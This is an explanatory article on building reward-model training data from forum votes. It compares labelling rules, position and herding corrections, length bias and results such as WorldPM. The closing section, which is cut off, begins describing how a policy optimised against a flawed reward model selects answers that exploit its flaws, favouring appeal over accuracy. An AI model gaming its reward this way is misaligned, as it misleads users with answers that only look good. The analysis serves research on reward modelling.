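|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2–4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5–10 | 3 | 4 |
| 11–21 | 4 | 5 |
| 22–44 | 5 | 6 |

An answer needs roughly twice as many votes to move up a row, so many small leads disappear. For example, answers with scores of 6 and 10 fall in the same row and don't make a pair. Rounding also removes some of the effect of herding, because a 25% boost to a high score adds about 0.32 to the logarithm, which changes the rounded value only about a third of the time.

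The rule is much less effective against luck. It still pairs answers with scores of 1 and 2, although one extra voter could account for the difference. Luck alone would rarely produce a lead of 100, but the rule doesn't pair answers with scores of 400 and 500 because both logarithms round to 9. The rule also doesn't correct for exposure, so an answer that twice as many people see will tend to rise by one row.

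Taking only one pair from each question helps with pages that have many answers, where voters seem to rely most on position. A dataset with every possible pair would contain far more pairs from those pages.

The bonus for acceptance gives extra weight to the judgment of the person who had the problem. It has the same effect as doubling the votes, so an accepted answer with a score of 2 ranks above an unaccepted one with 4. But the tick also attracts votes, and by 2021 many accepted answers had spent years pinned to the top of the page. Some of them therefore benefit from both the bonus and the extra votes.

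Before training, Askell and colleagues converted each pair of answers into two comparisons. The winning answer ranked higher with a "good" tag than with a "bad" one, and the losing answer ranked higher with a "bad" tag than with a "good" one. They expected this format to transfer better between datasets with different scales. It doesn't correct any distortion in the votes, because the votes still determine which answer deserves the "good" tag.

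### Keeping only pairs that the later answer won

The original Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) and its successor deal with exposure more directly by including a pair only if the higher-scored comment was posted later. This excludes pairs in which the higher-scored comment may owe its lead to extra time on the page.

In the earlier example of two equally good answers posted three hours apart, with scores of 40 and 5, the plain rule labels the first one as better, while the timestamp rule discards the pair.

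*SHP-2* extended this approach from 18 subreddits to 70 and added 59 Stack Exchange sites. It included only Reddit posts with scores of at least 10, comments with scores of at least 2, and Stack Exchange questions with scores of at least 5. It allowed Stack Exchange answers with negative scores because these were probably inaccurate rather than abusive, which makes them useful examples.

They also excluded moderators' comments. This makes sense on subreddits where moderators mostly post warnings, but many r/AskHistorians moderators are experts who answer questions. The moderator's answer about the old photographs of soldiers, for instance, could not have entered the dataset.

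Both example pairs pass the timestamp test. The test doesn't help with the raspberry pair, because a two-second difference hardly affects exposure. In the academia pair, the Einstein story got more votes despite being posted 6.4 hours later, which is some evidence that voters preferred it.

A later answer can still have an unfair advantage. Its author may have a gold badge that attracts votes, or one lucky upvote may lift it above an older answer with a score of 1. On a page sorted by score, the higher position then brings it more votes. SHP's creators acknowledge, with thanks to Stoddard, that visible scores influence voters, so a model trained on their data may not predict how people would vote independently.

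The rule also changes which questions remain in the dataset. Earlier comments tend to have higher scores, as *SHP-2* notes, so the rule probably discards more than half of all pairs.

Many of the discarded answers may have deserved to win. If the first answer solves the problem completely, later ones will rarely get more votes, and the question will contribute few pairs or none. The remaining pairs probably over-represent questions whose early answers were poor or incomplete.

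A less obvious problem is that the later answer now wins every time. Late answers often contain signs that they came late, such as "as others have said" or a correction of an earlier answer. A reward model could learn to reward these phrases even when they add nothing. Unfiltered data would have trained it to penalize them, but less strongly, because earlier answers win more often but not always.

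Researchers still use these labels. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) takes its comparisons for r/explainlikeimfive from SHP. For Stack Exchange, it draws on another public dataset and uses every pair of answers with different preference scores.

### Making the margin depend on the votes

The rules so far decide which answer wins but don't tell the reward model by how much. Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft wanted the model to separate two answers further when the vote was more lopsided. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, started with 905,000 Stack Exchange questions on which at least one answer had 30% more upvotes than another. They then replaced the Bradley–Terry loss with a margin loss:

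$$\text{loss} = \max\big(0,\ \text{margin} - (r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}})\big), \qquad \text{margin} = \log_{10}\frac{\text{votes for better}}{\text{votes for worse}}$$

The loss is zero once the difference between the two rewards reaches the margin. The margin is 0.30 when one response has twice as many votes as the other, and 1 when it has ten times as many.

The 30% threshold excludes questions where all the answers did about equally well. It has little effect when scores are low, because an answer with 2 votes has 100% more than an answer with 1. The margin has a similar weakness because it depends only on the ratio of the scores, not on the number of votes. The margin is 0.31 for the raspberry pair and 0.40 for the academia pair, so the model has to separate the two academia answers further, even though their scores add up to only 7. One more upvote for the losing academia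 answer would reduce that pair's margin to 0.22, while one more for the raspberry-stain comment would barely change the margin of its pair.

It is unclear how much this matters in practice, since Wang and colleagues found that the size of the vote gap hardly affected the trained model.

Rosset and colleagues acknowledged that upvotes are noisy and that popular answers tend to become more popular, so they added pairs whose labels don't depend on which answer got more votes. In one type, any answer to the question counted as better than an answer to a similar question. The researchers chose the losing answers in proportion to their upvotes, so the model couldn't pick the winner just by recognising the length or style of a popular answer. In another type, a language model inserted believable errors into a sound answer, and the corrupted version became the loser. People checked each type of pair,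 and the researchers dropped any type for which these checkers preferred the intended winner less than 70% of the time.

The researchers added the pairs with answers to other questions because they thought a model trained only on votes would never see an irrelevant answer. The raspberry-stain comment on Reddit is a counterexample. With 166 points, it would also have been labeled better than any earlier, serious suggestion with a lower score.

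### Replacing the label with a probability

A label normally treats the winner as certainly better. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, replaced this certainty with an estimate of how likely a person is to prefer each answer. If the answers have $v_1$ and $v_2$ votes, the target probability for the first is

$$p = \frac{v_1 + c}{v_1 + v_2 + 2c}$$

The constant $c$ works like a number of imaginary votes that each answer has before counting. Cho and colleagues start with a Beta$(c, c)$ distribution for the chance that a person prefers the first answer. They treat the votes as independent choices between the two answers, which updates the distribution to Beta$(v_1 + c,\ v_2 + c)$, and they use its mean as the target. With $c = 1$, the value they used, scores of 101 and 9 give a target of 0.91, and scores of 15 and 14 give 0.52.

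The reward model then learns from both possible outcomes, weighted by $p$ and $1 - p$. As with ordinary labels, the loss is lowest when the reward gap equals the logarithm of the odds:

$$r_1 - r_2 = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{v_1 + c}{v_2 + c}$$

This stops the model from learning a large difference between answers with scores of 15 and 14. But the target is about 0.67 for both example pairs, even though the evidence for them is very different. Under the method's own assumptions, there is a 14% chance that most people would prefer the losing academia answer, and practically no chance that most would prefer the losing raspberry-stain comment. Averaging removes this distinction. Cho and colleagues considered drawing a random target from the distribution each time, which would have preserved it, but chose the average to keep training stable. A larger $c$ would also separate the pairs, with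 targets of 0.67 for the raspberries and 0.56 for academia at $c = 10$, but the researchers found that $c = 1$ worked best.

Forum voters can upvote two answers or ignore both, so they aren't choosing between them. Cho and colleagues also used SHP's scores as vote counts, but each score is upvotes minus downvotes plus 1. A comment with 103 upvotes and 100 downvotes would therefore count as having 4 votes, which hides the disagreement that the method is supposed to capture.

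Exposure remains in the target as well. An answer's expected score is its exposure multiplied by its net chance of an upvote, so if we ignore $c$, the ideal reward gap is

$$r_1 - r_2 \approx \ln\frac{\text{exposure}_1}{\text{exposure}_2} + \ln\frac{\text{net chance}_1}{\text{net chance}_2}$$

The model cannot separate the two terms. In the earlier example of answers with 1,000 and 200 viewers, the exposure term is 1.61 and the other term is −1.10. They sum to 0.51, so the model should learn to give the first answer a reward 0.51 higher, even though its viewers liked it less.

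Cho and colleagues hoped that soft targets would reduce the influence of answers that are engaging but not very helpful. In their example from r/explainlikeimfive, someone asked why the same shower water feels different on the head and the body. The top comment, with 6,018 points, explained that we sense the transfer of heat rather than temperature. A comment telling the asker to google "human homunculus" got 21 points, and one explaining how wet hair slows the change in temperature got 9. The formula sets a target of 0.69 in favor of the homunculus comment over the hair comment. That is less confident than an ordinary label but slightly more so than the target for the Pectinex suggestion.

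Here is how all the rules treat the two example pairs:

| Rule | Raspberries (340 and 166) | Academia (5 and 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | 340 wins | 5 wins |
| Rounded logarithm, if neither is accepted | 8 against 7 | 3 against 2 |
| Is the winner the later answer? | Yes, by 2 seconds | Yes, by 6.4 hours |
| Does it have at least 30% more votes? | Yes, 105% more | Yes, 150% more |
| Margin | 0.31 | 0.40 |
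| Soft target with $c = 1$ | 0.67 | 0.67 |

None of the rules reverses either label. If the asker had accepted the academia answer with a score of 2, the rule used by Askell and colleagues would have produced a tie and dropped the pair.

### Weighting votes by the chance of being seen

Instead of filtering pairs or softening labels, a developer could try to correct the scores. If only some of a page's visitors see an answer, its votes can stand in for those of the visitors who missed it:

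$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{score}}{\text{chance that a visitor sees the answer}}$$

Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting. In the example with 1,000 and 200 viewers, suppose the page had 1,000 visitors and the answers scored 20 and 12. Everyone saw the first answer, so it keeps its 20 points. One visitor in five saw the second, so each of its votes counts five times and its score becomes 60. The label now favours the second answer, which scored higher per viewer.

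The correction also magnifies the effect of chance. If the second answer's 12 points came from 14 upvotes and 2 downvotes, chance would typically move the score by about 4 points in either direction, or 20 points after weighting. If only 1% of visitors had seen the answer, every vote would count 100 times.

A bigger obstacle is that forums don't record who saw each answer. A developer could estimate exposure from an answer's position, but if 40% of visitors saw the second answer instead of the estimated 20%, its corrected score should be 30, not 60. Weighting also doesn't correct for herding.

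A related problem is what to make of people who see an answer and don't vote. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, studied it for chatbots, where users sometimes copy an answer they like. Their method, ImplicitRM, assumes that a copy occurs only if the user likes the answer and is also inclined to act. If these have probabilities $y$ and $t$, the chance that a user who did nothing still liked the answer is

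$$\frac{y(1-t)}{1-yt}$$

Suppose 60% of users like an answer. If 90% of users are inclined to act, there is only a 13% chance that someone who does nothing likes it. If 10% are inclined to act, the chance is 57%, so doing nothing is only weak evidence of dislike. On a forum where far fewer than 10% of readers vote, it would be almost no evidence.

ImplicitRM estimates both probabilities from the text of the question and answer, but the data directly show only their product. If 6% of people copy an answer, 60% might like it and a tenth of those act, or 10% might like it and most of those act. The researchers proved that their training objective is unbiased if the method correctly estimates how many silent users belong to each group, which is difficult. Their experiments used datasets with explicit ratings and simulated which users would act, so they don't show how well the method would work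 on real forum votes.

### Counterfactual voting adjustment

Liu and colleagues developed a method, counterfactual voting adjustment, that tries to remove position bias and herding together. It estimates how people would have voted on an answer if it had stood elsewhere on the page and had different earlier votes. To do this, it uses the order in which votes arrived, which makes it possible to reconstruct roughly what each voter saw. The model for each vote is

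$$P(\text{upvote}) = \text{sigmoid}\left(q + \lambda R + \nu L + \frac{\beta}{1 + D}\right)$$

Here $q$ is the answer's quality, $R$ is the share of its earlier votes that were positive, $L$ is its length relative to the other answers, and $D$ is its position, counting from 1 at the top. The numbers $\lambda$, $\nu$ and $\beta$ measure how strongly voters respond to earlier votes, length and position. The position term is $\beta/2$ for the top answer, $\beta/3$ for the second and $\beta/10$ for the ninth, so most of the drop comes near the top of the page.

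The method finds the values that best explain the recorded votes, with a penalty on extreme values. It then compares all answers under the same conditions by calculating each one's average chance of an upvote over the positions and vote histories typical of the community.

The method gives more weight to votes that were harder to get. Liu and colleagues illustrated this with two imaginary answers that each receive three upvotes, one always at the top of the page and the other always just below it. The estimated quality is 0.466 for the top answer and 0.486 for the lower one. In another example, two answers both end with a score of 0, but one receives three upvotes followed by three downvotes, while the other receives upvotes and downvotes alternately. The method rates the first lower, at −0.146 against −0.118, because its downvoters went against a visible majority.

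To test the method on a larger scale, the researchers simulated votes on answers whose quality they had chosen. For a simulated version of the politics site, ranking by score put about 69% of answer pairs in the right order, compared with 74% for the adjusted ranking. An older method, the Chinese Voting Process, did almost as well as the adjusted ranking. But the researchers generated the votes with the model the method is based on, so these results only show that the method works if voters follow that model.

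For real votes, nobody knows the answers' true quality, so Liu and colleagues compared the rankings with two substitutes, the sentiment of the comments under each answer and GPT-4o's helpfulness ratings. They used data from 120 Stack Exchange communities up to October 2022. The table shows roughly how often each ranking agreed with GPT-4o about which of two answers was more helpful. These figures are calculated from the published rank correlations and ignore ties.

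| Community | Score | Chinese Voting Process | Counterfactual voting adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 54% | 61% | 63% |
| Ask Ubuntu | 53% | 56% | 59% |
| React (part of Stack Overflow) | 54% | 58% | 59% |
| MathOverflow | 55% | 51% | 57% |
| Philosophy | 57% | 58% | 58% |
| Code Golf Meta | 59% | 58% | 58% |

The adjusted ranking beat the ordinary score in 81% of the 120 communities by this measure, and in 79% by comment sentiment. The improvement was large on the politics site, but the adjustment made the ranking slightly worse on Code Golf Meta, where users discuss how to run a site for programming puzzles.

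These results are less independent than they look, because both substitutes depend on what commenters wrote. The researchers showed GPT-4o the comments along with each answer and told it to take them into account. A popular answer probably attracts more corrections because more people read it. If so, the comments make popular answers look worse than they are, and any method that ranks those answers lower will appear to improve the ranking.

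The model also uses only the votes people cast, so it can't distinguish an answer that few people saw from one that many people read without voting on. This means it doesn't fully correct for exposure. It assumes that, apart from length, nothing influences both an answer's earlier votes or position and the next person's vote. An author's badges could easily influence both. Liu and colleagues say the model could include an author's reputation, but they left it out of these tests.

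The method also needs more data than most preference pairs provide. Reddit datasets such as SHP contain final scores but not the order of the votes. On Stack Exchange, Liu and colleagues excluded questions with fewer than five answers besides the accepted one, and they ignored each answer's first vote because no earlier votes could have influenced it. If the losing academia answer got its score of 2 from two upvotes, the method could use only one of them. On busier pages, a developer could label pairs by adjusted quality instead of score, but Liu and colleagues designed the method to rank answers on a website and did not train a reward model with it.

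## What reward models trained on forum votes learn

Whichever rule produces the labels, a developer has to test the trained reward model to find out what it has learned. Testing it on more pairs from the forum shows only how well it predicts votes, including any popularity bias in them. To test for accuracy, the developer needs pairs from another source, such as a right and a wrong answer to the same maths exam question.

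### Votes as a first stage of training

Askell and colleagues trained language models with up to 52 billion parameters (adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size) on millions of pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. They then trained them further on a small dataset for each test task, such as choosing the better summary of an article, the most sensible ending to a description of an event, or the right judgement about an ethical situation.

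The first stage helped most when the second used few training pairs. With 500 pairs for the final task, the first stage clearly improved models with more than about a billion parameters but didn't seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the advantage shrank.

Training on the Wikipedia pairs also helped, even though they contain no votes, so the benefit of training on votes does not prove that votes identify good answers. Each Wikipedia pair consists of a vandalised passage and the version that an editor restored. In another experiment, the researchers kept the higher-voted Reddit comment from each pair and replaced the lower-voted one with text from a language model. Training on the new pairs prepared models better than the original pairs did for choosing endings, and somewhat better for judging summaries, perhaps because both tests contain machine-written text. It made no consistent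 difference on ethics. Much of the benefit may therefore come from practice at telling better text from worse, which data without votes can also provide.

Comparisons with "good" and "bad" tags prepared models better than plain rankings, by about 5 percentage points when the final task had 500 training pairs and 2 points when it had 5,000. Askell and colleagues suspected that a model trained on rankings learns a rigid order, which it has to unlearn if the next task orders things differently. To check, they gave 676 made-up symbols an arbitrary order, trained models on scrambled versions of it, and then trained them on the correct one. The more scrambled the first order was, the more examples the models needed to learn the correct one. With enough scrambling, they did worse than models that had skipped the first stage. Learning only which symbols belonged in the top half worked about as well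 as learning a moderately scrambled order.

Training on the comparisons alone helped when there were very few pairs for the final task, but with more pairs the model ended up worse than one not trained on the votes. The researchers solved this by also training the model to predict the text of the winning answers, word by word. They hypothesize that comparisons alone let a model rely on "trivial" features, such as the length of a text or how often certain words appear in it.

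Four years later, Wang and colleagues confirmed the main result on a larger scale with WorldPM. They took a 72-billion-parameter model already trained on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and fine-tuned it on annotated datasets of different sizes. With about 7,000 annotated pairs, the Stack Exchange training raised the model's accuracy at picking the correct answer to a maths problem from 70% to 77%. With 800,000 pairs, it raised accuracy from 79% to 83%. On programming problems, accuracy rose from 71% to 79% with the small dataset but hardly changed with the large one. Safety tests showed no consistent improvement.

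### Differences between forums

Wang and colleagues also tested what models learn from votes without a second stage. They trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums, and one on pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics site alone. The table shows how often each copy chose the intended answer on four benchmarks. "User choices" come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. "Verified answers" are pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer on subjects such as maths, programming and science. RewardBench and RM-Bench mix several kinds of question. The table includes ArmoRM, an existing public reward model, for comparison.

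| Training data | User choices | Verified answers | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 69.0% | 60.9% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 77.0% | 60.7% |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 84.4% | 72.5% |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| ArmoRM | 60.2% | 64.3% | 89.8% | 75.4% |

Stack Exchange did best of the three forums on every benchmark, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the quality of its data. This may be right, but the experiment doesn't separate the voters' contribution from other differences between the forums. Stack Exchange also has stricter moderation, and its answers probably look more like chatbot answers than typical Reddit comments do.

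The verified-answer column comes closest to testing accuracy. The Stack Exchange model scored 62% there, so it gave the wrong answer the higher reward in 38% of pairs. It led the Quora model by only about 4 points, compared with 15 on RewardBench. The verified pairs are difficult, though, and even ArmoRM scored only 64%.

Most surprisingly, a model trained only on votes about mathematics did about as well on general questions as one trained on votes about everything. Wang and colleagues infer that human preferences carry over from one subject to another. But votes on proofs can't teach a model which cooking advice is true. The model presumably learned a general habit from the votes, such as favouring complete and careful answers, and relied on its earlier training as a language model for the facts.

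### Training on 15 million pairs

For the main experiment, the researchers trained models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters on their 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. They tracked the loss on test pairs as the amount of training grew.

All three models steadily improved at spotting flawed answers in tests that pair a sound answer with a well-written one that is off-topic, is incomplete or contains a planted error. The loss followed a power law, so each doubling of the training data reduced it by about the same proportion.

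Larger models improved on more of the six objective tests, which covered programming, maths, exam questions and precise instructions. The smallest model didn't improve on any of them. The middle one improved slightly on basic programming and following instructions, but its loss rose on harder tests, including one with graduate-level science questions. Only the largest improved on all six.

Training on more votes did not help any of the models predict subjective judgements, whether these were choices by Chatbot Arena's visitors, ratings by trained annotators, or judgements by GPT-4. The losses soon levelled off or rose.

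Oddly, the training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million training pairs. Wang and colleagues call this "a moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had learned a more general way to represent preferences. They show the drop in only one run, so it would be worth repeating the experiment before drawing strong conclusions from it.

### Why error detection doesn't prove that votes are accurate

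Wang and colleagues suggest that reward models score polished but faulty answers too highly partly because they have had too little training data. Stack Exchange votes aren't necessarily accurate just because a model trained on them gets better at finding errors. All three models learned from the same votes, but only the largest, with 72 billion parameters, improved on every objective test, so the votes can't explain the difference. The largest model had presumably learned more maths, science and programming before it was trained on the votes.

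Votes may only need to show such a model which way to use its knowledge. Suppose it can already recognise which of two answers is accurate, and accurate answers win 55% of otherwise equal pairs. The best reward gap is then

$$\ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 0.20$$

The gap is small, but it always favours the accurate answer, so the model would score 100% on a test whose pairs differ only in accuracy, even though 45% of its training labels were wrong.

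The same model could do badly on another test. Suppose that longer answers win 65% of pairs in which both answers are equally accurate, so that being longer adds about 0.62 to an answer's reward. If the effects of length and accuracy simply add up, a long inaccurate answer will get 0.42 more than a short accurate one. The model would then prefer the inaccurate answer whenever it was the longer one, so its score would depend heavily on how many such pairs the benchmark contains.

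The WorldPM results do support a weaker conclusion, that Stack Exchange votes tend to favour accurate answers or answers with some closely related trait, such as careful reasoning. Without that tendency, training on more votes should not have made the largest model better at objective questions. This adds to the studies of insecure code, which compared answers to different questions and found no such tendency. But the WorldPM results don't show how strong the tendency is. Measuring that would require checking the accuracy of the answers in a sample of the training pairs.

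The paper's examples show how hard it is to tell knowledge from style. One question from Chatbot Arena asked whether $a + c$ must divide $b + d$ if $a$ divides $b$ and $c$ divides $d$. One chatbot gave a false proof that it must, and the other gave a counterexample, since 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13. The visitor chose the false proof, but WorldPM gave it a reward of −1.84 and the counterexample 0.76, which amounts to a 93% chance that the counterexample is the better answer.

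In the second example, a visitor asked for a concise browser script and chose a short one that couldn't work, while WorldPM gave a higher reward to a longer one that worked. WorldPM was right in both examples, but the correct answer was also much longer each time, and the counterexample had bold labels and separate steps. A reward model that scored answers only by length would have made the same two choices.

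### Length

To test how much WorldPM relied on length, Wang and colleagues split some held-out Stack Exchange pairs by whether the longer or shorter answer had more votes. Early in training, the model chose the higher-voted answer in 82% of pairs where that answer was longer, but in only 57% where it was shorter. With more training, the 82% figure stayed roughly level and the 57% figure slowly rose.

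For one of the training pairs, the model had to learn to score the shorter answer higher, so favoring longer answers would give the wrong result. Someone asked whether a planet that doesn't rotate could have gravity. The answer with a score of 4 explained in a paragraph that everything with mass has gravity. The answer with a score of 0 discussed tides, the Moon and Pluto at length before it got to the planet's gravity.

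The early model didn't just copy the voters' taste for longer answers but exaggerated it. Suppose that the longer answer wins 60% of pairs. The model would choose it in 82% of those pairs and in 43% of the others, or 66% overall. The researchers measured the exaggeration with the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables. If the two answers in each pair come in random order, it works out as

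$$\phi = 2 \times (\text{share of pairs in which the longer answer is chosen}) - 1$$

In this example, phi is 0.20 for the voters and 0.33 for the model. In the real data, the model's coefficient was also higher than the voters' throughout, but the difference shrank with more training and larger models. Lists, headings and bold type had a similar but weaker influence.

A reward model will naturally exaggerate voters' tendencies somewhat. If longer answers win 60% of the time and the model has learned nothing else that separates two answers, its best guess is the longer one every time. Length has less influence as the model learns to recognise other qualities.

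This suggests that a developer who trains on a small sample of votes will get a reward model that relies heavily on answer length. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (*A Long Way to Go*, 2023) trained a reward model on 100,000 pairs of Stack Exchange answers, less than 1% as many as WorldPM used. They compared it with one trained on people's judgements of answers from WebGPT, a web-browsing system, and another trained on RLCD, a set of conversations with automatically generated labels. They also trained each model again on balanced data in which, for any given difference in length, the shorter answer won as often as the longer one.

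| Training labels | Accuracy | Correlation of reward with length | Accuracy, balanced data | Correlation, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange votes | 70% | 0.55 | 61.9% | −0.09 |
| Human judgements (WebGPT) | 61.5% | 0.72 | 52.6% | −0.13 |
| Automatic labels (RLCD) | 80% | 0.67 | 73.1% | 0.62 |

The Stack Exchange model originally predicted votes 20 percentage points more accurately than guessing. Balancing the data removed the correlation with length but also lowered accuracy by 8 points. Some of that drop may have come from having less training data, since balancing usually means discarding pairs. Another intervention lowered the correlation to 0.37 and raised accuracy to 72.6%, so a model can predict votes just as well while relying less on length.

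The table also shows that length bias isn't unique to forum votes, since the rewards trained on human judgements of WebGPT followed length even more closely. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports the same problem in a reward model trained on human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Removing the bias entirely might be a mistake, because people often rate a thorough explanation above a vague one and sometimes explicitly ask for detail. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) presents a method for reducing the bias but leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length.

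Training on votes can even make a reward model less likely to prefer a wrong answer because of its style. Wang and colleagues tested this with OffsetBias, in which the wrong answer is well written but contains errors or misses the point. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on the small annotated dataset chose the right answer 64% of the time. Training it first on Stack Exchange votes raised this to 82%. When the researchers statistically removed the influence of length and formatting, the score rose only from 79% to 87%, so more than half of the original gain seems to have come from relying less on style.

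The researchers suspect that this change also explains why more votes didn't help on subjective tests. As the model stopped scoring longer answers higher, it disagreed more with judges who still preferred them. Chatbot Arena's data gives this some support, since the largest model overtook the middle one after the researchers adjusted for style. But even with the adjustment, the models didn't improve with more votes. The adjustment also made little difference to the results for trained annotators, whose ratings the models didn't get better at predicting either, so style can't be the whole explanation. The people who vote on Stack Exchange and the people who rate chatbots may want different things from an answer.

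### Narrow leads and disputed votes

A lead of one or two votes could easily be luck, so pairs with wide leads should make better training data. Wang and colleagues tested this by sorting pairs into four groups by score gap and training a model on each group. The last column is the average over RMB and the four benchmarks in the previous comparison of forums.

| Gap between scores | Verified answers | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Average of five benchmarks |
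|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 59.4% | 79.9% | 75.2% | 70.3% |
| 3–5 | 59.5% | 84.2% | 73.6% | 71.3% |
| 6–10 | 59.3% | 85.5% | 73.2% | 71.3% |
| 11 or more | 60.5% | 85.2% | 71.1% | 70.7% |

The researchers concluded that the gap doesn't matter, and the average scores are within about a point of one another. But training on the narrowest leads gave scores about 5 points lower than training on the widest on RewardBench, and 4 points higher on RM-Bench.

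Narrow leads can be less reliable than wide ones without lowering a reward model's benchmark score, because a benchmark counts only which answer gets the higher reward. Suppose the better answer wins 65% of the pairs with a narrow lead and 85% of those with a wide one. The reward gaps that best fit these rates are 0.62 and 1.73, and both put the better answer first. Wide leads can also be wrong, because herding and differences in exposure can produce them, and these errors are systematic.

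The researchers originally assumed that forum votes were noisy, so they scored each pair with a strong existing 72-billion-parameter reward model and dropped the pair if the model's ranking differed from the voters'. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the remaining pairs.

| Training data | Verified answers | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 57.7% | 69.0% | 60.9% |
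| Quora, filtered | 62.9% | 85.4% | 74.4% |
| Stack Exchange | 62.1% | 84.4% | 72.5% |
| Stack Exchange, filtered | 64.1% | 84.9% | 73.5% |

Filtering greatly improved the Quora data but did little for Stack Exchange. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that Stack Exchange's quality control had already made its data reliable. Another possibility is that the models learned the filter's preferences, which would explain why the filtered Quora model did about as well as the filtered Stack Exchange model. Even so, filtering transfers only part of a filter's accuracy to the trained model. In a larger test on 2 million Stack Exchange pairs, two filters scored 71% and 73% on verified answers, but they raised the trained model's score from 63% to only about 65%, even when used together.

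They also trained models on Stack Exchange pairs that the filter had rejected. If the votes in these pairs had been unrelated to what the benchmarks measure, the models should have scored about 50%, but they scored much lower. The model trained on the pairs where the filter disagreed most strongly with the voters scored 16% on RewardBench and 35% on verified answers. Reversing all its choices would have produced scores of 84% and 65%, about the same as those of a model trained on the pairs that the filter kept.

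Wang and colleagues conclude that filtering only makes the new model reproduce the filter's judgments. They argue that apparent contradictions in forum data are genuine human preferences, and that developers should leave them in. They are probably right about the filter, but the experiment doesn't establish that the rejected votes are genuine preferences. If every vote had been a coin flip, the filter would have kept the pairs where the coin happened to match its judgment, and a model trained on those would have learned to imitate the filter. A model trained on the rejected pairs would have learned to do the opposite. So these opposite results could appear even if the votes contained no information.

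A model trained on unfiltered pairs scores well above 50%, which is better evidence that votes contain information. Training on the rejected pairs led a model to favour the wrong answer about two-thirds of the time when answers could be verified. Even if these pairs reflect genuine preferences, a developer who cares about accuracy has little reason to keep them.

### Answers to other questions and answers by chatbots

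Forum voters compare answers that people wrote to the question on the page. A reward model may also have to judge answers that miss the question or that a chatbot wrote. Rosset and colleagues trained a small model (220 million parameters) on Stack Exchange votes alone and tested it on both kinds of answer.

In the first test, a model had to find the top-voted answer among the real answers to a question and about 40 answers to similar questions. It scored 100 points for ranking that answer first, 50 for second, 33 for third and so on. The researchers also tested the reward model from StackLLaMA, a 2023 project in which the company Hugging Face used Stack Exchange votes to train Meta's language model LLaMA to answer questions.

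| Ranking method | Stack Exchange | r/explainlikeimfive | r/history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest answer first | 15.0 | 6.2 | 15.0 |
| StackLLaMA's reward model | 26.8 | 8.3 | 9.8 |
| Small model, votes only | 31.2 | 11.1 | 24.0 |
| Small model, votes and irrelevant answers | 64.3 | 54.5 | 63.1 |

StackLLaMA's reward model has about 30 times as many parameters as the small one, but did worse in all three columns. On history questions, putting the longest answer first would have worked better than using the model. Rosset and colleagues conclude that good training signals matter more than size.

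Adding pairs with irrelevant answers roughly doubled the small model's score on Stack Exchange and raised it even more on Reddit. This supports the researchers' suspicion that a model trained only on votes doesn't learn to reject answers to the wrong question. But the added pairs closely resembled the test, so some improvement was to be expected. The largest WorldPM model learned to spot off-topic answers without such pairs, which suggests that enough votes and a more capable language model can make up for the missing pairs.

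The results for chatbot answers were worse. The researchers wrote 500 difficult questions with no single right answer, collected answers from several 2023 chatbots, and asked at least three annotators to compare each pair. The votes-only model agreed with the majority in only 38.3% of cases, below the 50% expected from random guessing. It tended to rank answers from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, at the top and GPT-4's near the bottom. The annotators preferred GPT-4's answers to ChatGPT's 94% of the time.

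Adding other kinds of training pairs, one after another, eventually solved the problem:

| Training pairs | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|
| Votes only | 38.3% |
| Plus answers to other questions | 34.2% |
| Plus ChatGPT's answers, with and without search results | 56.5% |
| Plus answers with planted errors or irrelevant sources | 65.9% |
| Plus combinations of the two top-voted answers | 66.8% |

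Agreement rose above 50% only once the training data included text by a chatbot, so the votes-only model may have failed mainly because it had never seen chatbot writing. Models trained on votes can do better. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Stack Exchange pairs, and it agreed with Chatbot Arena's visitors 63% of the time. That model was about 30 times as large, and the questions were different, so it isn't clear which difference mattered more.

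Rosset and colleagues also asked annotators to compare the forum's top-voted answer to a question with the worst one. The annotators preferred the top-voted answer in 79% of 134 comparisons. The answers in most preference pairs are closer together than these, so annotators probably agree with the votes less often on an ordinary pair.

The annotators were also an imperfect standard. When they compared a top-voted forum answer with a chatbot's answer that contained planted errors, they chose the forum answer only 61% of the time. They also preferred ChatGPT's ordinary answers to the top-voted ones in 57% of comparisons. A reward model trained only on votes can learn which of several human answers voters liked best, but the votes contain no direct evidence about how those answers compare with a chatbot's.

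## What happens when a language model is optimised for votes

Forum voters never see the answers a policy writes during training. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, asking people to rate new answers after every round would be expensive, so the reward model scores them instead. A flaw in the reward model that affects few of the forum's own pairs can then affect many of the policy's answers, because optimisation selects for answers that exploit it.

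### A model with accuracy and appeal

Suppose the reward for an answer has two parts:

$$R = Q + bS$$

$Q$ is the answer's accuracy, and $S$ is its appeal, meaning anything in the text that wins votes without making the answer truer. Both follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, so we can measure them in standard deviations. Their correlation is $-\rho$, so if $\rho$ is above 0, more appealing answers tend to be less accurate. The weight that the reward model gives to appeal is $b$.

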